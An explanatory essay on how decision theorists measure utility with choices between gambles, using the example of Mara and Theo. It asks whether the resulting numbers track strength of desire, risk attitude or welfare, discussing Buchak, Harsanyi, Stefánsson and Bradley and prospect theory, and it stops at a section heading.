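# Risky choices, felt desires and the measurement of welfare

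## What does willingness to take risks reveal about an agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. One of the theory's basic tools converts an agent's willingness to gamble for an outcome into a number for how much the agent wants it. Economists and philosophers use these numbers to explain behaviour and advise on policy, and some add them up across people to judge which policy is better overall. Whether it is legitimate to add them up this way depends on what they measure.

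Suppose two people, Mara and Theo, are choosing how to spend the summer. Both like staying at home least and a month of travelling most, with a week at a lake in between. When a friend asks where in between, both say the lake feels halfway. The friend then offers to let each of them swap the lake for a gamble that gives them the month of travelling with some chance and otherwise leaves them at home. Theo accepts once the chance of travelling passes 50%, but Mara accepts only once it passes 70%.

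Mara and Theo understand the odds equally well and report the same desires, so something other than desire seems to separate them. It is probably risk attitude, meaning how far an agent seeks or avoids uncertainty beyond how good it finds each outcome. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) describe this possibility in *What Is Risk Aversion?* and credit it to the philosopher Lara Buchak. On this view, two rational people may value a bet's outcomes alike, agree on the probabilities and still disagree about taking it, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable. The standard way of measuring utility doesn't allow for that description, and instead assigns Mara and Theo different utilities for the lake.

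### Preferences, felt desires and welfare

An observer who watches Theo swap the lake for a 60% chance of travelling can attribute to him a preference for the gamble. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning one attributed to an agent on the evidence of what it chooses or would choose. The definition includes hypothetical choices because the method relies on many choices that nobody ever faces. Even an actual choice can mislead. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who takes an apple over a banana because he mistakes the banana for a wax one, which is no evidence that he likes apples better. Someone who is indifferent and picks at random also appears to have a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains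 the choice. The view that preferences just are dispositions to choose is popular among economists.

A felt desire is one experienced as attraction or aversion, such as a craving, a longing or a dread. People often act against their strongest felt desire. Someone who gets up early out of duty, for example, may feel only a desire to stay in bed. Decision theorists count both motives as part of utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" to cover everything that motivates the agent, including bodily cravings, terror, moral commitments and the wish to be a certain kind of person, and some of these motives may be unconscious. An outcome can therefore have high utility for an agent who doesn't feel strongly about it.

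Welfare, or well-being, is how well an agent's life goes for that agent. Until the early twentieth century, writers on utility mostly used the term for a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, were sympathetic to the ideas that only pleasure and pain matter morally and that only pleasure and pain ultimately move people. Anyone who holds both ideas can use one word for what people pursue and what is good for them. Without those ideas, what people pursue can differ from what is good for them. A mother may knowingly take on hardship for the sake of her children. A woman whose abusive partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him may do what she most wants to do and be worse off for it.

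Aggregation means combining the welfare or preferences of several agents into one ranking of outcomes. Someone who has a week at the lake to give away, and wants it to go where it will do more good, has to aggregate. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a ranking of outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, using the utilities that underlie their choices between gambles. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit this result with helping to open up the theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

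### The lottery method

Mara's ranking of the three summers is not enough to put a number on her desire for the lake. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that they reveal only an order of preference. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, and 100, 0 and −8 represent it equally well.

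Numbers that only rank outcomes can't guide decisions under uncertainty, because their averages depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes labelled 2 or 4, and another to outcomes labelled 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Relabelling the top outcome 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

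Frank Ramsey found a way round this in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles as well as between sure things. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The procedure works as follows for Mara.

1. Give her worst outcome, staying at home, the number 0, and her best outcome, the month of travelling, the number 1.
2. Offer her the lake for certain against a gamble with a chance *p* of travelling and a chance 1 − *p* of staying at home.
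3. Vary *p* until she finds the two offers equally good. At a low *p* she keeps the lake and at a high *p* she takes the gamble. Her point of indifference is 0.7.
4. Record that value of *p* as her utility for the lake.

The result is her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, or vNM utility, for the lake: the number an outcome receives on the basis of the gambles the agent would accept for it. Step 4 relies on a rule about how agents value gambles. The expected utility of a gamble *L* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its chance:

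EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₖ*u*(*x*ₖ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the outcomes, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ their chances and *u* the agent's utility function. If Mara ranks gambles by this formula, the gamble she finds as good as the lake has a utility of (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7, so the lake also has a utility of 0.7 for her. Theo's point of indifference is 0.5, so the lake has a utility of 0.5 for him.

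| | Staying at home | Week at the lake | Month of travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's report of how it feels | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mara's vNM utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Theo's report of how it feels | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Theo's vNM utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The method can also assign utilities to outcomes better or worse than both fixed points. Suppose Theo would be just as happy with the month of travelling as with a 50% chance of a year of it and a 50% chance of staying home. The month is worth 1 and home is worth 0, so half the utility of the year must equal 1, and the year is worth 2. For something worse than home, such as a summer in hospital, we look for a gamble between hospital and the month of travelling that he finds exactly as good as home. If that gamble has a 25% chance of hospital and a 75% chance of travelling, then 0.75 + 0.25*u* = 0, and hospital is worth −3.

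We can also use these numbers to work out how Mara and Theo should choose between gambles that weren't used to find them. Suppose each is offered a choice between a coin toss for the lake or travelling and a gamble with an 80% chance of travelling and a 20% chance of home. The coin toss is worth 0.85 to Mara and 0.75 to Theo, and the other gamble is worth 0.8 to both, so Mara should take the coin toss and Theo should take the other gamble. If Mara did the opposite, an observer would have to conclude that she had misunderstood the offer, that her desires had changed, or that she doesn't rank gambles by expected utility.

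### What the agent's preferences must be like

The method seems circular, because it answers the ordinalists' doubts about numerical utilities by assuming that the agent already maximises average utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the method applies this rule backwards, working out the agent's desires from their choices rather than the best choice from their beliefs and desires. Measuring anything that one can't observe directly takes some assumption of this kind about how it connects with things one can observe, and the assumption can turn out false. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions on an agent's preferences under which the method succeeds. The textbook's version has five conditions.

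Completeness requires that for any two outcomes or gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether an agent should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, since an agent who has to choose will choose something. But completeness can fail if preferences are judgements, because the agent may not have made one.

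Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. John Broome's character Maurice appears to break this rule. He would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because he thinks it cowardly to stay. No set of numbers can represent preferences that run in a circle. A trader could also exploit them by charging Maurice small fees to swap one option for another until he was back where he began, with less money. On Broome's approach, if staying at home after turning down the mountains differs for Maurice from staying at home after turning down Rome, the description of the outcome should include that difference, which removes the circle.

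Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. If Mara preferred the lake to every gamble that carried any risk of staying at home, step 3 would never end and she would have no vNM utility for the lake, though she could still rank the three summers.

The fourth condition, independence, concerns gambles that share a part. Suppose Mara likes the lake at least as much as some gamble *G*. Then she must also like "the lake on heads, a month of travelling on tails" at least as much as "*G* on heads, a month of travelling on tails", and the same must hold for any shared outcome, whatever its chance. Many people's choices break this condition. Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953, and Stefánsson and Bradley explain it in terms of what people will give up to remove a risk. Many people will give up a 10% chance of raising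 their prize from $1 million to $5 million if that cuts their chance of winning nothing from 1% to zero. They refuse the same trade when the chance of winning nothing is large either way. No assignment of utilities to the prizes reproduces both choices.

Finally, reduction requires that only the overall chances of the final outcomes count. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent enters a draw, and the draw gives a 50% chance of travelling. This must be exactly as good as a single 25% chance of travelling. An agent who enjoys the suspense of two stages enough to give something up for it fails this condition.

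The von Neumann–Morgenstern representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a utility function of the kind the method is meant to find, one that ranks every gamble by expected utility in the same order as the agent does. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate or feel anything. Many decision theorists argue that a rational agent's preferences would meet the conditions, and hence that rational agents maximise expected utility, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to that claim. The theorists' argument also assumes that the function recovered from the gambles is the agent's true utility function, a measure of how much it wants things. The theorem doesn't establish this, and philosophers dispute it.

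### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Giving Mara's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1 was a convention, like the choice of a temperature scale. Celsius sets 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point. Fahrenheit has a different zero and a smaller degree, and neither scale is the correct one. Ratios between temperatures therefore mean nothing on these scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so doubling the temperature in Celsius does not double it in Fahrenheit.

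Any vNM utility function *u* can likewise be replaced by *au* + *b*, where *a* is a positive number and *b* is any number. If *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, Mara's utilities become 20 for home, 27 for the lake and 30 for travelling. The gamble with a 70% chance of travelling is then worth (0.7 × 30) + (0.3 × 20) = 27, which again matches the lake. Because the chances in any gamble add up to 1, its new expected utility is *a* times the old one plus *b*, and since *a* is positive, the ranking of gambles stays the same.

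Changing the scale preserves the ratio between differences. On the first scale, the step from home to the lake is 0.7 and the step from the lake to travelling is 0.3. On the second, the steps are 7 and 3. On both scales, the first step is seven-thirds of the second. For Theo, the two steps are equal on every permissible scale. So, as far as their gambles go, Mara and Theo really do differ in where the lake falls within each one's own range.

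Mongin and Pivato point out, against a common misreading, that functions other than those of the form *au* + *b* also put gambles in the right order. Cubing the expected utility of every gamble, for example, leaves Mara's ranking unchanged, with the lake and the 70% gamble now tied at 0.343. But the cubed value of a gamble is no longer the average of the cubed values of its outcomes, which for the 70% gamble would be 0.7. Only functions of the form *au* + *b* keep the expected utility formula intact.

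The free choice of *a* and *b* is harmless when studying a single agent but causes trouble when comparing two. Suppose that there is one place at the lake and that whoever doesn't get it stays at home. On the numbers in the table, the place is worth 0.7 to Mara and 0.5 to Theo, which seems to be a reason to give it to her. But 0, 1 and 2 describe Theo's gambles as well as 0, 0.5 and 1 do, and on those numbers the place is worth 1 to him. No choice that either of them would make favours one set of numbers over the other. The measurer chose to run both scales from 0 to 1 without having found out that Mara's best summer is as good for her as Theo's is for him.

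The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines two people who have the same preferences over all possible options, including gambles, but feel differently about them. One has a negative disposition and finds nothing especially good, while the other finds some options excellent and others sheer torture. The lottery method would assign them identical utility functions, which would not reflect this difference in feeling.

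### Two gaps

Two gaps therefore separate what Mara and Theo would gamble from how much good the lake would do each of them. One is between Mara's gambles, which put the lake at 0.7, and her own report, which puts it at 0.5. She may want the lake more than she realises. Or her report may be accurate, and the higher figure may come from a dislike of risk or from a fear she feels only when she has to choose. Some decision theorists doubt that people can tell how much they want an outcome without considering the gambles they would take for it, and would put little trust in her report. Theo's two numbers match, but that is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, since a bold person who wanted the lake more than he admitted could give the same two numbers.

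The other gap is between Mara and Theo, and more careful reports of the same kind would not close it. When both say the lake feels halfway up, the ends of the scale are each person's own summer at home and own month of travelling. If Theo's range runs from mild boredom to mild pleasure and Mara's from misery to delight, the same answer means a small gain for him and a large one for her.

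## Is willingness to take risks the same as strength of desire?

Mara's gambles put the lake at 0.7, but she reports 0.5. Whether the two figures conflict depends on what the 0.7 measures, and decision theorists disagree about that. Some hold that vNM utility is the only meaningful measure of how much she wants the lake, while others think it also reflects her attitude to risk. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) argued that people often misread these numbers because they forget that von Neumann and Morgenstern left out the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself. On his reading, the 0.7 measures how important the lake is to Mara, provided no thrill or dread of gambling affected her choices.

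### Can anyone be risk-averse about utility?

The online essay *Pinpointing Utility* defends a strict version of the view that vNM utility is all there is to measure. One of its examples is a gamble that doubles a person's remaining lifespan with a 60% chance and otherwise kills them. Someone with 40 years left who accepts would live another 48 years on average, so anyone who gives every year the same utility has to accept. If death now is worth 0 and 40 years are worth 1, refusing means 80 years are worth less than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. The second 40 years then add less than two-thirds of what the first 40 add.

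Many people would refuse this gamble and still believe that each year of life is as valuable as the last. They may have good arguments for that belief that don't involve uncertainty. According to *Pinpointing Utility*, such arguments have no bearing on their utilities, because giving every year the same utility just means being willing to take gambles like this one. We may compare vNM utilities and average them, weighted by probability, but any other use of them is a mistake.

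"Risk-averse about utility" then becomes a contradiction. Stefánsson and Bradley call someone risk-averse about a good if they prefer any amount of it for certain to a gamble with the same average amount. A person who prefers $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing fits this description for money. But the lake has a utility of 0.7 because Mara finds it exactly as good as a gamble with an expected utility of 0.7. If she meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, she therefore can't prefer the lake to such a gamble.

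The contradiction comes from how we assign the numbers, and Mara could still be risk-averse about some other quantity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider the possibility that utility is the square root of well-being. Five units of well-being for certain then have a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of ten units or none has an expected utility of about 1.58. The agent prefers the certain option, even though both average five units, and so is risk-averse about well-being while still meeting every condition of expected utility theory. The strict view must therefore also claim that, apart from the gambles, there is no definite amount of well-being or desire to be risk-averse about.

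In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves makes a similar claim about well-being, in reply to Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that Harsanyi never connected vNM utility to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk retell her comparison with someone moving boxes in a warehouse, who can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through the door. But if they call one box "twice the size" of the other, they could mean twice the length, twice the volume or twice the area of a face. Similarly, Mara may know how she ranks the three summers even if there is no fact about how the gaps in how much she wants them compare. We could then use her gambles to define the gaps, but the 0.7 would be partly our convention and wouldn't show that she wants the lake more than she had realised.

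But the gaps can also be compared without gambles. The most general method Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe is to ask the agent to rank changes. Would Mara rather have a summer at home upgraded to the lake, or the lake upgraded to a month of travelling? If she finds the two upgrades equally good, the lake goes at 0.5 on the scale, and more such questions fill in the rest. Other methods need stronger assumptions. Counting how many years in one state are worth a year in a better one assumes that extra years never bring diminishing returns, and counting the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure between two outcomes assumes that every step is worth the same. Ranking changes requires only that Mara's answers are consistent with one another. Experimenters have asked people questions like these and compared the answers with the gambles they chose.

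A defender of the strict view can reply that utilities only have to represent choices, whatever goes on in the agent's mind. Stefánsson and Bradley raise three problems for this reply. People often want to explain a choice by saying that the agent took an option because it had the highest expected utility for them. Advisers use utilities to recommend choices, so the utilities have to exist before the choices are made. And a theory of how rational people make up their minds has to distinguish the different reasons they might have. These problems don't refute *Pinpointing Utility*, which warns against using the numbers for anything but gambles. But someone who asks how much Mara wants the lake usually wants to know more than which gambles she would take.

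### One choice, two possible reasons

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the utilities von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from gambles were not the psychological quantities that earlier economists had called utility. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a related warning that it is a fallacy to infer how strongly someone feels about different changes from the sizes of the utility differences. Mara's step from home to the lake is 0.7 and her step from the lake to travelling is 0.3, but this does not show that the first would feel more than twice as big to her. The numbers summarise her choices between gambles, and nobody has asked her to compare the steps.

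A story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson, which Stefánsson and Bradley retell, shows how the inference goes wrong. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he likes. He refuses to trade it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler calls this nonsense, because he has trained himself to be neutral about risk and refuses only because a second and third copy are almost worthless to him. If one copy is worth 1 to him and three are worth 1.1, the gamble is worth only 0.55.

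Another person might want each copy equally, so that the gamble offers 1.5 on the same scale, but refuse it because they hate gambling. Someone using the lottery method would conclude from the refusal alone that the extra copies add little utility for both people. Some doubt that people can tell such reasons apart by introspection. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the gambler can know he didn't refuse out of a dislike of risk without knowing precisely how much he wants a third copy.

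### Splitting vNM utility in two

If vNM utility combines strength of desire with risk attitude, we can write it as

*u*(*x*) = *f*(*w*(*x*))

Here *w*(*x*) is how strongly the agent desires outcome *x* when no risk is involved, and the function *f* represents the agent's attitude to risk. James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin used this kind of separation in 1982 to define risk aversion relative to strength of preference. If *f* is a straight line, the agent is neutral about risk and *u* measures the same thing as *w*. If *f* rises more and more slowly, the agent is averse to risk, and if *f* rises faster and faster, the agent seeks risk.

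For Mara, *f* has to turn 0.5 into 0.7 and leave 0 and 1 unchanged. For example, *f*(*w*) = *w*^0.515, which is close to a square root, does this. Suppose she can swap the lake for a 60% chance of travelling. The gamble's average strength of desire is 0.6, more than the lake's 0.5. But *f* raises the lake to 0.7 and leaves the gamble at 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she keeps the lake. For Theo, *f*(*w*) = *w*, so the lake stays at 0.5, below the gamble's 0.6, and he swaps.

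Mara's gambles fit this split, but they fit others equally well.

| | Strength of desire for the lake, *w* | Risk attitude, *f*(*w*) | vNM utility of the lake, *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Mara is cautious | 0.5 | *w*^0.515 | 0.7 |
| If Mara is neutral about risk | 0.7 | *w* | 0.7 |
| If Mara is bold | 0.8 | *w*^1.6 | 0.7 |

All three Maras accept and refuse the same gambles, because the expected utility formula uses only *u*. For any *w* that puts the outcomes in the right order, there is an *f* that turns it into *u*. Asking her about another thousand gambles would measure *u* more precisely but give no reason to prefer one row of the table over another.

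Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, imagine two observers of someone who turns down gambles for money. One thinks that each extra dollar matters less to this person, and the other thinks that the person just dislikes risk. Both explanations fit the choices they have seen. Alaoui and Penta propose measuring the value of money against a second good. They look at how the person trades money for this good when nothing is uncertain, which shows how much each sum of money is worth to them. The second good must be neutral, meaning that having more of it doesn't change which money gambles the person accepts.

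That second requirement limits what *f* can be. Adding the same amount to the value of every outcome must leave the ranking of gambles unchanged. The only functions that allow this, apart from straight lines, are exponential curves:

*f*(*w*) = (1 − *e*^(−*αw*)) / *α*

A positive *α* means aversion to risk and a negative one means attraction to it. Dietrich reached a similar result in work on welfare. The power function *w*^0.515 doesn't meet the requirement. If a gift adds 1 to the value of each of Mara's three summers, they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and under the power function she swaps the lake for a chance of travelling once that chance passes 54% instead of 70%. Under an exponential curve with an *α* of about 1.69, she swaps at 70% with or without the gift.

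The two curves also give different predictions for outcomes Mara hasn't been asked about. Suppose a weekend at the lake feels to her a quarter of the way up from the worst outcome to the best. The power function predicts that she would swap it for a gamble once the chance of the best outcome reaches 49%, while the exponential function predicts 42%. So more gambles can help to find the shape of *f*, but only after something other than gambles has fixed *w*.

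We know *w* in advance for a firm that only maximises profit. Every dollar counts the same, so *w* is a straight line. Alaoui and Penta point out that the firm's *f* may still be curved, so economists are wrong to infer, as they often have, that such a firm must be neutral about risk. A curved *f* could explain why many firms buy insurance. But actual firms might also insure because bankruptcy is costly or because their managers fear for their jobs, so the insurance alone doesn't prove that *f* is curved.

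### Harsanyi's outcome utility

Harsanyi distinguished outcome utility, the value an agent places on the possible results of a gamble, from process utility, the value they place on the act of gambling. A roulette player who would enjoy playing even for matchsticks gets process utility from the excitement. If vNM utility contains only outcome utility, Mara refuses to risk the lake for a 60% chance of travelling because the lake matters a great deal to her compared with the other two summers.

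An outcome can matter a great deal to someone without arousing an intense feeling. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, lists three things that "Jack's desire for A is stronger than his desire for B" could mean. Jack may feel the desire for A more intensely, he may prefer to satisfy it if he can satisfy only one, or he may actually act on it. Jack smokes heavily. After much thought, he has decided that the pleasure isn't worth the danger to his health, and he has sought medical help to quit, but he seldom resists the urge to smoke. He acts on his desire to smoke, and perhaps feels it more intensely, although he would prefer to quit. Harsanyi bases utility on preference. Both of Mara's numbers could then be right, 0.5 as a measure of how the lake feels to her and 0.7 as a measure of how much it matters to her.

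*A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) discusses an example the economist Jacob Marschak gave in 1950 of why process utility doesn't fit into vNM utility. A mountain climber who has no wish to die prefers a 95% chance of survival to an 80% chance, but also prefers it to a 100% chance, because he loves danger. No pair of utilities for living and dying can reproduce these preferences, since if living is better, certain survival must be best. Marschak called the climber irrational, but Le Menestrel argues that he can reasonably give some weight to both his preference for the safest result and his enjoyment of a risky climb.

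Le Menestrel applies the same idea to Allais's choices. Many people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Both options are gambles, so the choice shows which results they prefer. By the independence condition, they must also prefer the following results to a certain million: a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. When they take the certain million anyway, he infers that they dislike gambling itself. The inference depends on independence holding for results, which people who take Allais's choices as evidence against independence would not accept.

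We can run a similar test for Mara. A dread of gambling could distort her choice between the lake for certain and a gamble, since only one option involves gambling. Le Menestrel notes that we can avoid this by comparing gambles only with gambles. So we offer her a 50% chance of the lake against a chance *p* of travelling, with home as the alternative in both. If the lake is worth 0.7 to her, she will be indifferent when *p* is 0.35. If it is worth only 0.5 and a fixed dread of gambling explains the rest, she will be indifferent when *p* is 0.25.

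Suppose she answers 0.35. Harsanyi would conclude that the lake's outcome utility is 0.7. But the cautious Mara in the table, who desires the lake at 0.5, would give the same answer. She needn't feel any thrill or dread, and she meets all five conditions. When chance decides the outcome, she just gives more weight to an improvement near the bottom of her range than to an equal one near the top. So ruling out process utility isn't enough to show that *f* is a straight line. Harsanyi would also have to count her caution as part of how important the outcomes are to her, and people who separate risk attitude from desire deny that it is. The economist William Fellner had a similar complaint about theories that leave out the "specific utility of gambling", which he considered an innocuous phrase for people's whole reaction to uncertainty.

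### Buchak's risk function

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory adds a risk function, *r*, to the agent's utilities and probabilities. To apply it, we put the possible outcomes in order from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. The value of the gamble is then

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

where *P*₂ is the chance of getting *x*₂ or something better, and so on up to *P*ₙ. The calculation starts from the least that the agent is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting at least that far. The function never decreases, and it gives 0 for a chance of 0 and 1 for a chance of 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

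Stefánsson and Bradley illustrate the theory with Ann and Bob, each of whom values every dollar equally. A coin toss pays $10 or nothing, and Ann would pay up to $5 to play but Bob would pay at most $3. With only two outcomes, the toss is worth *r*(0.5) × 10 under the formula. So *r*(0.5) is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, and we can explain the difference without saying that they want money differently.

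The theory can also treat Mara's report as accurate. If the lake is worth 0.5 to her and she is indifferent at a 70% chance of travelling, then *r*(0.7) = 0.5, and *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.94 fits. We can apply this function to the earlier choice between a coin toss for the lake or travelling and a gamble with an 80% chance of travelling and a 20% chance of home. The coin toss guarantees at least the lake, so it is worth 0.5 + *r*(0.5) × 0.5, or about 0.63. The other gamble is worth *r*(0.8) × 1, or about 0.65. Mara therefore chooses the 80% gamble, although an expected utility maximiser who values the lake at 0.7 chooses the coin toss.

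A choice between gambles can therefore be evidence for or against Buchak's account of Mara, even though it can't separate *f* from *w* within expected utility theory. The same risk function reproduces Allais's choices if Mara thinks $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 2.7 times as much as $1 million. Raising her chance of winning something from 99% to 100% increases *r* by about 0.019, compared with about 0.002 for raising it from 10% to 11%.

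But even Buchak's theory doesn't let us infer strength of desire from gambles alone. She takes *u* to represent desire and *r* to represent a separate attitude to risk. Someone could replace her *u* with *f*(*w*), as before, without changing any choice. Her theory can represent a risk attitude that expected utility theory can't, but we still need Mara's report or something like it to justify putting the lake at 0.5.

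### Risk attitudes as desires about chances

Buchak holds that the risk function measures how an agent structures the possible ways of achieving their aims, and that it represents neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept, because Buchak also describes a desire as something we try to make the world fit. Bob would like to hold $5 rather than a bet worth $5 on average, and he tries to make the world fit this attitude by turning down bets and hedging the ones he has. They conclude that his attitude to risk is a kind of desire.

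Stefánsson and Bradley build on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents find propositions more or less desirable. They add propositions about chances, such as "there is a 70% chance that Mara travels and a 30% chance that she stays at home". Mara can care about these chances in their own right, apart from what eventually happens. She might put home at 0, the lake at 0.5, travelling at 1 and this 70% chance of travelling at 0.5. In the lottery method, the value of the 70% chance would have to be the probability-weighted average, 0.7. In Stefánsson and Bradley's account it can be lower, and Mara's risk attitude is how desirability changes as the chance of travelling rises.

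Stefánsson and Bradley use two coins to illustrate a preference that their account can handle and Buchak's can't. An agent knows that one coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. Heads on either coin pays $10. The agent is 50% confident of heads on each coin, so Buchak's formula gives *u*($0) + *r*(0.5)[*u*($10) − *u*($0)] for each bet. Yet many people pay more to bet on the fair coin. If people care about chances themselves, the bets can differ in value, since the fair coin gives a 50% chance of winning and the other coin gives a chance of either 0% or 100%. Whether this counts in favour of their account depends partly on whether the preference is rational, which is disputed.

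On either account, Mara's gambles depend on more than her desire for the lake. Buchak thinks they also depend on how she goes about getting what she wants, while Stefánsson and Bradley think they also depend on a second desire, about how chances are spread. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, someone who makes Mara accept a gamble she would refuse frustrates one of her desires, even if she ends up travelling. But she need not feel that desire. She may dislike leaving her summer to chance without any sense of dread, as a careful accountant dislikes an unbalanced budget.

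### Where fear and disappointment belong

Mara may have a more ordinary reason for wanting a 70% chance. She may expect to be disappointed if she gives up the lake and ends up at home, or to spend an anxious week waiting for the result. We can treat these feelings as part of what the gamble would give her, or as part of her attitude to risk.

Suppose these feelings are part of the outcome. Losing the gamble then leaves Mara at home and disappointed, which is worse than an ordinary summer at home. If the lake is worth 0.5 to her and she is indifferent between it and a 70% chance of winning, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × *d* = 0.5, and the disappointing summer, *d*, is worth about −0.67. If the reason is instead anxiety, which she would feel whether she won or lost, it lowers the value of each outcome by 0.2. Either way she is neutral about risk, and the lottery method produced the figure of 0.7 because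 it wrongly treated losing as an ordinary summer at home.

*d* is difficult to measure. The lottery method must be able to offer every outcome for certain, but nobody can be certain of being at home and disappointed at having lost a gamble. Le Menestrel argues more generally that if "reached by gambling" is part of an outcome's description, the theory needs a case in which the agent is certain to get that outcome, and no such case exists. A second problem is that an observer who can add a disappointment of any size to any outcome can make almost any choice fit expected utility theory, so the observer needs independent evidence that Mara would be disappointed.

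If we treat the feelings as part of her attitude to risk, a summer at home is the same outcome in every gamble, and 0.7 is the lake's correct vNM utility. We then use *f* or *r* to explain why this utility differs from her report. But a week of anxiety would itself make Mara's summer worse, and this approach leaves it out of the outcomes.

The difference matters to anyone choosing for Mara. Suppose a friend can secretly replace her week at the lake with a draw that gives her a 60% chance of travelling, without her ever learning of it. If she required a 70% chance only because of the anxiety and disappointment she expected, the draw is better by her own standards, at 0.6 against 0.5, because she won't feel either. If she is unwilling to leave her summer to chance regardless of how she feels, the friend should let her have the lake, even though she would never know about the draw.

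## Do risky choices match the strength of preference people report?

Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people for the same two things we have from Mara: choices between gambles, and separate judgements of how much better one outcome is than another. If the choices depend only on how much people want each outcome, both sets of answers should put an outcome at the same point between the worst and the best. The two sets should differ if people's attitudes to risk also affect their choices.

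Smidts's *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997) is a large comparison of this kind, based on answers that 253 farmers gave over two years. Smidts separately measured each farmer's vNM utility and strength of preference for the same range of prices. An exponential curve fitted the relation between the two better than a straight line did. Alaoui and Penta's argument requires this exponential shape for the function *f* that turns strength of desire into vNM utility. The farmers' curves differed a good deal in how far they bent and in which direction. Most farmers were bold relative to their own strength of preference, so Mara's caution is not the general pattern.

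Studies of this kind usually assume that people rank gambles by expected utility, which implies that the choice of gambles shouldn't affect the utilities a researcher finds. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) cites a 1983 finding by McCord and de Neufville that utilities from different sets of gambles disagreed with one another about as much as they disagreed with people's riskless judgements. A gap between gambles and judgements might therefore come from how people handle probabilities, and the gambles could still contain good information about how much people want the outcomes.

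### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows for this. In the theory, people give a chance *p* a decision weight *π*(*p*) that may be larger or smaller than *p* itself. A gamble with a chance *p* of a good outcome *x*, and otherwise a less good outcome *y*, is worth

*π*(*p*)*u*(*x*) + (1 − *π*(*p*))*u*(*y*)

as long as both outcomes are gains. Experiments suggest that people typically give small chances too much weight and large chances too little, with the crossover at about one third. A two-thirds chance gets a weight of only about 0.51.

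For gambles with two outcomes, this is Buchak's formula with *π* in place of her risk function *r*. She considers the weighting a reasonable attitude to risk, while economists who use prospect theory mostly consider it an error. On either view, the lake's utility for Mara is *π*(0.7), not 0.7.

Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for the average person's weights in 1992:

*π*(*p*) = *p*^0.61 / (*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

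This gives *π*(0.7) = 0.53, so the corrected figure for the lake is close to Mara's report of 0.5. But the same formula lowers the figure from Theo's gambles from 0.5 to 0.42, which no longer matches his report. Theo may not weight probabilities as the average person does. A correction based on averages can improve the match between two measures for a group while making it worse for some of its members.

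### An experiment with francs

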